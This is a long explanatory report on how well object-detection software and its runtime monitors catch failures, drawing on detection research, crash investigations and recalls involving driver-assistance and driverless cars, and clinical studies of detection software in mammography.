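This test provides little evidence about how the program would handle a deer on a busy road, because none of the unfamiliar images contained a familiar object. If the detector finds three cars with confidence 0.95 and misses the deer beside them, the image's uncertainty is 0.05, so the program accepts the image.

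The other problem is false alerts, which are likely to outnumber real ones because unknown objects are rare, as with alerts for rare lesions in a clinic. The harm depends on how the system responds. Slowing down slightly for a false alert may be harmless, but SMIRK's anomaly check discarded the detection, so its false alerts made the system ignore a construction worker.

### Predicting failure from internal features

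A detector's internal features hold more information than its list of boxes, and a second model can learn which features tend to accompany errors. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, build such a monitor as follows:

1. They run a trained detector on labelled images that it has not seen and calculate mAP separately for each frame.
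2. They label the lowest-scoring frames as failures. The developer chooses what percentage to include.
3. They take the last layer of the network's backbone and calculate the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each feature map.
4. They train a small classifier to predict the failure label from these numbers.

In use, the classifier needs no labels and can issue warnings frame by frame. The team tested it with Faster R-CNN on people and cars in KITTI and BDD100K. It flagged 52% to 66% of the low-scoring frames when the training and test images came from the same dataset, and 79% to 82% when they came from different ones.

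The higher figures are less impressive than they look, because the paper doesn't report how many acceptable frames the monitor also flagged. In another of its results, a monitor trained on BDD100K flagged 81% of the low-scoring frames in KITTI, with an AUROC of 0.587. AUROC can't be lower than the share of low-scoring frames flagged multiplied by the share of acceptable frames not flagged, so this monitor must have flagged at least 28% of the acceptable frames.

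Rahman and colleagues also tested the average confidence of a frame's boxes as a warning sign. On KITTI this had an AUROC of 0.32 to 0.36, which means the detector more often did well on frames with lower average confidence. If the detector finds one obvious car and misses everything else, the frame's average confidence is still high.

Per-frame mAP combines misses, false alarms and badly placed boxes, so a low score doesn't show that the detector missed anyone. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, predict missed people directly. They label an image unsafe if the detector YOLOv8 misses anyone in it. Their monitor compares YOLOv8's internal features with features of the same image from DINO, a forerunner of DINOv3. It converts each set of features into a list of 64 numbers and is trained to make the two lists similar if YOLOv8 found everyone and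 dissimilar otherwise. Low similarity triggers a warning. A meaningless input should also trigger one, because two unrelated lists are unlikely to be similar by chance.

The team set the monitor's limit so that it would flag 5% of the COCO images in which YOLOv8 missed nobody. The table gives the share of people that YOLOv8 found in the images the monitor accepted. The nearest-neighbour method is a standard check for unfamiliar images.

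| Images accepted by | COCO | COCO-O, weather | COCO-O, all six groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| no monitor (all images) | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
| nearest-neighbour check | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| DINO comparison | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

On COCO, YOLOv8 missed 35.7% of all people but only 15.5% of those in images the monitor accepted. At least 57% of the missed people were therefore in images the monitor flagged. For the weather images, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 16%. Recall on the unfamiliar images averaged 34.2%, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that recall was about 85% on both ordinary and unfamiliar images.

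On ordinary COCO images, three standard checks for unfamiliar inputs were barely better than guessing at separating safe from unsafe images, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.55, while the DINO comparison had 0.93. Most of the detector's misses evidently happened in images that looked normal, so a monitor that looks only for unfamiliar inputs will overlook them.

Zimmermann and colleagues don't report the total share of images that their monitor rejects. This could be large, because an image counts as unsafe even if the only person missed is a tiny figure in a crowd. In a city centre, such a monitor could warn almost constantly, even if it were right nearly every time. Their labels would be more useful for driving if they covered only people close to the car's path. The monitor also has to run DINO alongside the detector, and the team has not measured the delay.

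### Recognising degraded images

Becker and colleagues take a narrower approach in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, monitoring the quality of the image. They train a small extra branch on the detector's features, using images that they have blurred, compressed or otherwise damaged. Training pulls together the branch's outputs for different scenes with the same damage and pushes apart those for different kinds of damage. They call the resulting arrangement the "degradation manifold". The monitor uses the average output for clean images as a reference point and raises a warning when the output for a new image is too far from it.

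The table shows the share of corrupted COCO images that each monitor flags when the limit allows false alerts on 5% of clean images.

| Monitor | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| degradation manifold (YOLOv10) | 74% | 79% | 91% |
| histograms of internal features | 11% | 25% | 60% |
| confidence of the top three boxes | 10% | 21% | 47% |

The detector's own confidence is a poor indicator of mild image damage. Even BRISQUE, an older image-quality formula that uses only pixel values, had an AUROC of 0.75 at the lowest severity, compared with about 0.53 for confidence. The new monitor adds only 0.67 milliseconds to the detector's running time of 4.87 milliseconds.

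Real weather is harder to recognise. Becker's team kept only images with obvious fog, snow or rain from three driving datasets. AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.97, with better results when the training images included simulated weather. Without simulated weather in training, the monitor could hardly distinguish light snow from clear weather (AUROC 0.51). Tesla's degradation detection system has a similar purpose on the road.

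Across 120 combinations of damage type and severity, those that the monitor recognised most easily also tended to reduce mAP most, with a rank correlation of 0.85. But this correlation is between averages, and a damaged image doesn't always lead to a miss. The monitor may warn about a noisy image of a large lorry that the detector still finds, and give no warning about a sharp image of a half-hidden child that the detector misses. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not estimate whether the detector is correct.

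### Conformal prediction

A detector can also fail by placing a box too imprecisely to be safe. Some networks predict their own margin of error, but Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2019) found in *Can We Trust You?* that a lidar detector's estimates of its position errors were badly calibrated. Conformal prediction sets the margin from errors measured on separate labelled data, so it works even if the network's own estimates are wrong.

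Suppose an engineer wants the boxes to enclose the whole object at least 90% of the time. The engineer collects 199 correct detections and measures, for each one, how many pixels the true box sticks out beyond the predicted box on the worst side. If n is the number of calibration boxes and α is the accepted error rate, the margin is the kth smallest of these errors, where

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

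With 199 boxes and an error rate of 10%, k is 200 × 0.9, or 180. If the 180th smallest error is 12 pixels, the software extends every new box by 12 pixels on each side. A box of 40 by 100 pixels becomes 64 by 124, which almost doubles its area.

If the new detection comes from the same source as the 199 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in a ranking by size. The chance that the new error is no larger than the 180th smallest old error is therefore at least 180/200, or 90%. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

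Stricter targets need more data. For an error rate of 0.1%, the formula gives k = 200, but there are only 199 errors to choose from, so the engineer would need at least 999 boxes. The 90% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 199 boxes, the true coverage for any one set would usually be between about 86% and 94%.

A detector can meet an overall guarantee while failing on a small group. If 10% of pedestrians are children, the boxes could enclose 93.3% of adults but only 60% of children and still reach 90% overall. Calibrating each group separately would fix this, but the software would have to recognise which group a pedestrian belongs to.

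Enlarging boxes doesn't help with missed objects, because they have no box to enlarge. If a detector finds 80% of pedestrians and its enlarged boxes enclose 90% of those, it covers only 72% of all pedestrians. A related method, conformal risk control, uses the calibration data to choose the confidence threshold. With 199 calibration images and a 10% limit on the average miss rate, the engineer lowers the threshold until the measured miss rate is at most 19/199, or 9.5%. This limits misses but can add many false alarms, and no threshold will meet the target if the network produces no box for too many objects.

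Both methods assume that new data resemble the calibration data. Suppose a car's detector is calibrated for 90% coverage in clear weather, but the car spends 20% of its time in snow. If none of the enlarged boxes enclosed the object in snow, overall coverage would be 72%. Calibrating on consecutive video frames also breaks the assumption, because their errors are not independent.

Weighted conformal prediction, one of two main ways to relax the assumption, corrects for a known change in the mix of conditions. If 10% of the calibration boxes come from night driving but the fleet will do 40% of its driving at night, the engineer gives each night error a weight of 4 and each daytime error a weight of 2/3 when calculating the margin. This correction requires errors at night to follow the same pattern as before, and it can't account for snow if no calibration image contains any.

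Adaptive conformal prediction changes the margin during use. After each prediction, the software updates its working error rate with the rule

new α = old α + γ × (target − error),

where error is 1 if the box failed to enclose the object and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and γ at 0.01, a failure lowers α by 0.009, which enlarges the next margin, and a success raises it by 0.001. In the long run, the failure rate approaches the target even if conditions change. But the software has to find out soon afterwards whether each box was right, and a car usually has no labels to check against.

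### Misses caught and false alerts

The most useful figure for deciding whether to rely on a monitor would be the share of dangerous misses it catches at a tolerable rate of false alerts. None of these papers reports that figure, so the table gives the closest results.

| Method | What it catches | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| calibrated scores | no objects without a box | not applicable |
| rejecting unfamiliar images (Oksuz) | AUROC of 0.84–0.86 on everyday scenes | no rate given with this result |
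| per-frame mAP prediction (Rahman) | 52–82% of low-scoring frames | not reported |
| DINO comparison (Zimmermann), COCO | at least 57% of missed people | 5% of images with nobody missed |
| DINO comparison (Zimmermann), weather | at least 16% of missed people | not reported |
| degradation manifold (Becker) | 74–91% of corrupted images | 5% of clean images |
| conformal margins | no objects without a box | not applicable |

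The DINO comparison comes closest because it counts missed people, but it doesn't distinguish a pedestrian in the car's path from a spectator in the background. Its much weaker result on weather images is also a concern, since the warning matters most in bad weather.

A false-alert rate of 5% is far too high for driving if every alert makes the car react. At ten frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so 5% would mean up to 1,800 false alerts. One false alert an hour would require a rate of about 0.003%. Many of the 1,800 would come in runs of consecutive frames, as misses do. The software could reduce the number of interruptions by waiting for several warnings in a row before reacting, but this would also delay its response to a real miss. Testing this trade-off requires video, but all of these results come from single images.

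## Whether other sensors and drivers catch missed objects on the road

When a detector misses an object and no monitor raises a warning, another sensor may still detect the object, or a human driver may see it and brake. Crash investigations and recalls show how often these backups fail. The investigations and recalls also include many cases where the sensors worked but a later step went wrong.

The official documents differ in what they establish. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates individual crashes and publishes findings on their causes. A recall filing is a company's description of a defect in its own product. An open investigation by NHTSA, the road safety regulator, records what the agency suspects and may end without a recall.

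### Objects the system did not respond to

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove under the trailer of a lorry turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was controlling the car at 74 miles an hour. The NTSB found that Autopilot was not designed to identify a lorry crossing the car's path and did not do so. The car had both a camera and a radar, and both missed the trailer, apparently for different reasons. Tesla said that the trailer's white side was against a bright sky, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the radar filters out anything resembling an overhead road sign, to avoid false braking.

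Stationary vehicles are a more common problem. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) covers two crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free assistance system. In San Antonio in February 2024, one hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 miles an hour and killed the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another hit two stationary cars at 72.4 miles an hour and killed their drivers. Neither the Ford drivers nor their cars braked or steered before impact. In both cases, the car in front of the Ford had swerved around what was stopped ahead moments earlier, and a car that does this can hide the obstacle until very late.

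BlueCruise uses cameras and radar, but radar is of limited help with stationary vehicles. It measures how fast an object is approaching, and a stopped car approaches at the same speed as a bridge or a road sign. Ordinary car radars locate objects too coarsely to tell these apart reliably, so many systems ignore radar signals from stationary objects unless the camera confirms them. The NTSB concluded that the Fords' collision-avoidance systems probably could not handle the combination of a stationary vehicle, highway speed and darkness.

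NHTSA is investigating similar crashes involving an add-on device from comma.ai that steers and controls speed in more than 325 car models. The agency opened the case on 21 September 2026 after five crashes that killed three people and injured eleven. According to Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026), the agency is looking at cases in which cars did not detect or respond to stopped or slow vehicles in their lane. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) describes all five as crashes into stopped vehicles. In Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota hit an empty police car that had its emergency lights on, and two passengers in the Toyota died.

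The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of comma.ai's open-source software that outsiders had modified. NHTSA still has to determine which hardware and software were active in each crash, and it has not found a defect. But according to Infobae, comma.ai warns on its website that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect its cruise control.

In January 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Actually Smart Summon, which lets Tesla owners move their cars remotely. Carrier Management (2025) reports four crashes in which the cars failed to detect posts or parked vehicles, and some users had too little time to react. NHTSA later closed the case. NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* explains that only a tiny share of sessions led to incidents and that Tesla had released six updates to better detect blocked cameras.

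### A pedestrian with changing labels

The crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 is the best-documented case of a car detecting an object but mislabeling it. An Uber test car with cameras, radar and lidar struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The NTSB reconstructed what the software calculated.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
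|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | moving into the car's path |

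The software never labelled her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software changed her label, it also ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it could treat a person who had walked steadily across a lane as standing still.

When the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed its response by one second. Uber had added this delay to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 miles an hour. By a rough calculation, immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 miles an hour. If the car had braked 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software had already classified her as a bicycle, it would have needed about 28 metres to stop and had nearly 50 metres available.

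Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking while its own system was driving, to keep the two from interfering with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on, and the car avoided the collision in 17 of them. A backup was available, though simulations by the manufacturer are weaker evidence than the recorded sequence.

In a benchmark, the wrong labels in Tempe would probably count as ordinary classification errors. But even with the label "unknown object", the planner could have avoided the crash if the software had kept a record of the object's movement. Tracking an object consistently can therefore matter more for safety than classifying it correctly.

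### Hazards detected but handled wrongly

Waymo's driverless cars carry cameras, lidar and radar, and several of the company's recalls involve hazards that its cars had detected. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected potentially impassable water, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio during extreme weather.

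Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Its interim remedy uses weather controls and map changes to keep them off fast roads when and where flooding is more likely. A detector that missed water less often would not have prevented this event, because the car had already detected the water and its software kept it driving.

The causes are less clear when cars entered closed freeway lanes. In April, six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix without recognising them. On 18 May, seven drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. In the May events, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo updated its software to address both problems and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

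The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* adds that another Waymo car tried to get around a police car that was holding back traffic.

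Waymo stopped freeway trips across the United States and filed a recall on 19 November, but it was still working on a remedy. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane events, so crash statistics would not include them. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers also excludes freeways. California's regulator acted because of the danger to road workers, before anyone was hurt.

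Waymo filed another recall the same day for how its cars respond to hand signals. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a crash on 8 May in which an officer waved a Waymo car to a stop. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into another vehicle. A report in NHTSA (2026) describes a similar crash that month in Austin, at 8 miles an hour with no reported injuries. The software had recognised the officer's signal but stopped following it once the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished installing a correction on 6 November.

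Waymo's cars have had similar trouble with school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo acknowledges that some of its cars stopped for a bus with flashing lights and then drove on before the lights stopped flashing or the stop arm retracted. The Straits Times reports that NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether Waymo's update had fixed the problem, since most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update.

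In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo says its car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 to under 6 miles an hour, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*. This is the company's account, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) only marks the start of an investigation. If the account is right, the detector wasn't to blame for the late detection and a better one would have made little difference, but driving more slowly beside the parked vehicles might have helped.

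### Poor visibility that went unnoticed

Tesla began removing radar from its driver-assistance system in mid-2021, leaving it to rely on cameras alone. It also introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened an investigation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) switched on. In one, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. By March 2026, the agency had counted nine crashes, including the fatal one. It then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step that often precedes a recall decision. The analysis, EA26002, covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

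NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Camera monitoring and object detection thus failed together, leaving drivers with a late warning or none.

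Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. Tesla's analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying all relevant crashes, so the true number may be higher. PBS News' *Federal regulators investigating why Tesla is slow in reporting crashes involving self-driving* covers a separate investigation into late crash reports. Tesla attributes the delays to a data-collection fault that it says it has fixed.

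When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it expressed concern about the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated" and listed six more recent incidents to examine. The agency has not concluded that the system has a defect.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In one, the agency asks for emails, test records and safety assessments related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it thinks is relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents are not public.

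NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to notice an obstruction, alert the driver and hand over control. It requests the monitor's hits, false alarms, misses and correct rejections, along with the confidence threshold, and asks whether changes that reduced false braking in poor visibility also led to more misses.

The letter also includes questions about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It lists 15 public statements for Tesla to assess, including a company post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Tesla's reply was due on 12 August. Neither the reply nor a recall decision appears to have become public by early December 2026.

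Snow caused the same kind of failure at low speed. NTD reports that in two of the Summon crashes, snow covered the forward cameras and the cars clipped parked vehicles. The owners did not stop the cars, even though they had no clear view in the app.

### How much a second sensor adds

Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1 object in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same object with a probability of 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million. But some misses usually share a cause. If β is the share of each sensor's misses that also affect the other, and p is the miss rate of each sensor, then

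probability that both miss = βp + [(1 − β)p]².

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both sensors miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |

If a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, both sensors miss together about 100 times as often as two independent sensors would. A third sensor with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared cause would still produce about 1 joint miss in 10,000. A parked SUV that hides a child is one such cause, since it blocks the view of both cameras and lidar.

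Weather can have the same effect even if the sensors have no parts in common. Suppose 1% of driving takes place in fog, and a camera misses 9% of objects in fog but only 0.01% in clear weather. Its overall miss rate is about 1 in 1,000. Two such cameras would both miss about 1 object in 12,000, even if their misses were independent within each type of weather. A radar that misses 1 object in 1,000 in all weather has the same overall miss rate as the camera, but under the same independence assumption, the camera and radar would both miss only about 1 object in a million. A developer should therefore measure how often both sensors miss the same object in each condition, instead of multiplying their average miss rates.

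The benefit of a second sensor depends on how the software settles disagreements between the two. These figures assume that the car responds if either sensor reports an object, which means it also responds to the false alarms of both. If each sensor produces one false alarm in ten hours, at different times, the car reacts needlessly about twice in that period. A car that responds only when both sensors report an object avoids nearly all of these false alarms, but it misses about 2 objects in 1,000, twice as many as with one sensor.

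### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

The case for using only cameras starts with this disagreement between sensors. In a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, Musk argued that Tesla's vision software had become so good that radar added more noise than information. He also argued that humans drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be able to do the same. If a coarse radar can't distinguish a stopped car from a bridge, the software must either brake for bridges or ignore the radar. Cameras are also cheap, so a company can put them in millions of cars and collect more unusual scenes for training.

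Supporters can add that more sensors would not have prevented many of the recorded failures. Uber's radar and lidar detected Herzberg, and Waymo's car detected the flood. Ford's radar did not prevent the crashes into stationary cars. In all these cases, better software might have helped more than another sensor.

Evidence on false braking is mixed. NHTSA investigated unexpected braking in 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, built around the time Tesla dropped radar. The agency had 314 complaints by February 2022, so using only cameras was not enough to prevent false braking. But reports fell from 45 in 2024 to three in 2026, according to The BRAKE Report's *NHTSA closes Tesla phantom braking probe*, and NHTSA closed the case. Tesla evidently reduced the problem without bringing radar back, although complaints about a particular set of cars may also decline for other reasons.

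Advocates of using several sensor types base their case on physics. Cameras need light from the scene, and glare or fog can remove the contrast between an object and its background. Radar sends out its own radio waves, which pass through fog and dust with little loss and are unaffected by the sun. Lidar provides its own light, so it works in darkness, but fog droplets and snowflakes scatter its laser pulses. Jalopnik's argument that poor visibility has little effect on either radar or lidar is therefore largely right for radar but overstated for lidar.

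The comparison with human eyes also has limits. Eyes handle extreme differences in brightness better than many car cameras, and drivers who can't see can shade their eyes or slow down. People also crash in fog, so a camera-only car that matched human drivers would still have avoidable crashes.

Tests of combined sensors, including the corruption tests by Dong's team, mostly favour using more than one type. Bijelic and others (2020) recorded more than 10,000 kilometres of driving in northern Europe with cameras, lidar, radar and a near-infrared camera. Their network weighted each sensor by how much information its signal contained. Although trained only on clear-weather data, it performed better in fog and snow than single sensors or simpler ways of combining them. This partly supports both sides, since extra sensors helped most when the software weighted them by the information in their signals.

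Tesla's view may have been less settled than its public statements suggest. *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 快科技, repeats earlier reports that Tesla engineers warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and that Musk overruled them. It also says Musk acknowledged in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but believed no satisfactory radar was available. These reports are second-hand, and better imaging radars have since become common.

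The case for a second type of sensor is strong in glare, fog and dust. The nine crashes under investigation occurred in conditions where cameras lose information, and better image-processing software can recover only part of it. The dispute over sensors matters less for closed lanes, hand signals and school buses, where the software has to interpret what the sensors already detect. Waymo's low crash rates don't settle the dispute, because its cars differ from Tesla's in much more than their sensors.

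### Automatic braking in the dark

Many cars have automatic emergency braking as a separate safeguard. It brakes hard if a collision is close, whether a person or an assistance system is driving. But its detectors can have the same weaknesses in the dark as the main system's.

The motoring organisation AAA tested pedestrian braking in four car models in 2019. At 20 miles an hour in daylight, the systems avoided hitting an adult crossing the road in 40% of runs. AAA found them ineffective at night. In a 2022 study of real crashes, Cicchino, a researcher at IIHS, found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes among cars with pedestrian braking, but no clear benefit on unlit roads in the dark. Headlights, speed and the small number of crashes in some groups complicate the comparison, but both results suggest that the systems work less well in the dark.

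Clothing can make night detection worse. IIHS reported in 2025 that two of three cars it tested hit a pedestrian dummy in more than four out of five runs. Reflective strips, which road workers wear to be seen, often made these two cars less likely to slow down. The third car avoided the dummy in all but one run, so the weakness was in particular systems rather than automatic braking in general.

These results go out of date quickly because manufacturers keep improving their systems. A newer US safety standard, which applies to new light vehicles from 2029, requires tests with pedestrians in darkness and higher-speed tests with stationary vehicles. The NTSB notes that the standard covers the kind of situation in which the two Fords crashed. Older cars without the improved systems will remain on the road for many years.

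### The driver as a backup

Whether a supervising driver can make up for a missed object depends on how soon the driver notices the problem. The table shows a car travelling towards a stationary vehicle at 74.7 miles an hour, the speed of the San Antonio crash, with an assumed braking rate of 7 m/s² once the driver has reacted to a warning.

| Warning before impact | Impact speed, 1.5 s reaction | Impact speed, 2.7 s reaction |
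|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 75 mph | 75 mph |
| 2 seconds | 66 mph | 75 mph |
| 3 seconds | 46 mph | 70 mph |
| 4 seconds | stops in time | 50 mph |
| 5 seconds | stops in time | 14 mph |

An attentive driver typically takes 1.5 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard. Zhang and others (2019) reviewed 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation and found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, with large differences between studies. An alert that comes "immediately before" a crash, as NHTSA describes in the Tesla cases, is therefore almost useless at highway speed. A driver who is watching the road can react sooner without an alert, but only if the hazard is visible. Fog that blocks the cameras' view may also hide a stopped car from the driver.

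Drivers often don't watch the road. NHTSA found that the lorry in the Williston crash should have been visible for at least seven seconds. The NTSB found that the Tesla driver had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes in which Autopilot was active. It blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for relying too much on the automation, and added that Autopilot's design permitted this overreliance. In Tempe, the safety operator was looking at her phone for much of the drive and looked up about a second before the crash.

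The two Ford drivers were also distracted. The driver in San Antonio was using the car's touchscreen. The driver in Philadelphia was impaired and probably using a phone, and was driving at 72 miles an hour where the limit was 45. At 72, a car needs about 75 metres to stop after the driver begins braking, compared with 29 metres at the limit.

Ford's driver monitoring did not prevent this. A camera tracked where drivers looked, but the NTSB found that a brief glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction alert, so a driver could look away repeatedly without triggering it. The system also could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. These faults can be fixed, for example by adding up glances away from the road over a longer period, but a driver who looks at the road may still be thinking about something else.

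Drivers can also become less attentive as they get used to a system. Researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 20 drivers for a month, half of whom had a car that could keep itself in its lane. By the end, those drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using the system as they were at the start. The sample was very small, but the result is consistent with the overreliance that the NTSB found in fatal crashes.

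The driver and software are less independent than they seem. Suppose the software misses 1 hazard in 1,000 and an attentive driver misses 1 in 100. Together they would miss 1 in 100,000. If the driver spends 20% of the time looking at a phone and misses every hazard while doing so, together they would miss about 1 in 4,800. Better software could make the driver miss a larger share of hazards, because people pay less attention when they rarely have to intervene.

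Defenders of supervised driving can fairly object that crash files are a poor basis for estimating how often drivers fail, because there is usually no report when a driver notices a car that the system missed and brakes. Companies could address this by publishing how often drivers intervene and how late. Driverless cars have no driver to intervene. Tesla put its first Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) notes that they have no permanent brake pedal or steering wheel, so a passenger who sees a pedestrian that the car has missed can't brake.

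## Whether detection software holds up in clinical use

Medical researchers can randomly assign patients to an examination with or without detection software, which gives stronger evidence than comparing vehicle crash rates. The results so far are good for breast screening but harder to interpret for colonoscopy, where most of the additional growths found are tiny.

### How medical detection is scored

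Sensitivity, the medical term for what computer scientists call recall, depends on whether testers count lesions or patients. Suppose a test set includes mammograms of 20 women with cancer, five of whom have two tumours, which makes 25 tumours in total. If the software marks 20 tumours, its sensitivity per lesion is 80%. If those 20 tumours are in 18 women, its sensitivity per patient is 90%. A per-patient count that ignores position can also hide errors. If the software misses a tumour in the left breast but marks harmless tissue in the right, the woman's cancer still counts as found.

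Testers also count false marks. If the software makes 200 in this set, it averages 0.5 per image, or 2 per woman. The free-response curve (FROC) plots sensitivity per lesion against false marks per image at every confidence threshold. The table gives three points on the curves of two imaginary systems.

| False marks per image | Lesions found, system A | Lesions found, system B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70% | 55% |
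| 0.5 | 80% | 78% |
| 2 | 84% | 93% |

A clinic that can tolerate only one false mark in ten images should choose A, while one that can tolerate two per image should choose B. An average over the whole curve, such as mAP, would not show this difference. mAP also falls when testers add images of healthy people, because lesions become rarer, whereas the free-response curve stays the same as long as the software makes false marks at the same rate on the new images as on the old ones.

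Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics Reloaded*, argue that the usual scores in medical imaging often don't reflect what doctors need. Their large international group agreed on a procedure in which researchers describe the clinical problem first and then choose measures to fit it. The description includes the size of the lesions and whether their outline or only their position matters. For polyps, one option is to fix the sensitivity at 95% and compare systems by their false positives. The group also warns against pooling images as if they were independent, because a hospital or patient with many images can then dominate the score.

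### Early software for mammograms

None of these measures shows what doctors will do with the software's marks, which has mattered a great deal in mammography. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms. The radiologist read the images unaided, then looked at the software's marks and reconsidered. This approach looked promising in accuracy studies. Warren Burhenne and others (2000) collected 115 old mammograms on which radiologists had missed a cancer that reviewers thought deserved follow-up. The software marked 89 of them (77%).

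Radiologists would have caught those 89 cancers only if they had acted on the correct marks and dismissed the false ones. That is difficult because, with about two false marks per woman and five cancers per 1,000 women, a radiologist sees at least 400 false marks for every cancer.

Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities, seven of which had introduced the software. At those seven, specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of cancers found per 1,000 women hardly changed, at 4.15 before and 4.20 after.

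The earlier study's results may not have applied more widely, because it covered only seven facilities and used film, which digital mammography was replacing. By 2008, American radiologists were using detection software on about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with the software to 129,807 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women in both groups, and sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, sensitivity was significantly lower with it.

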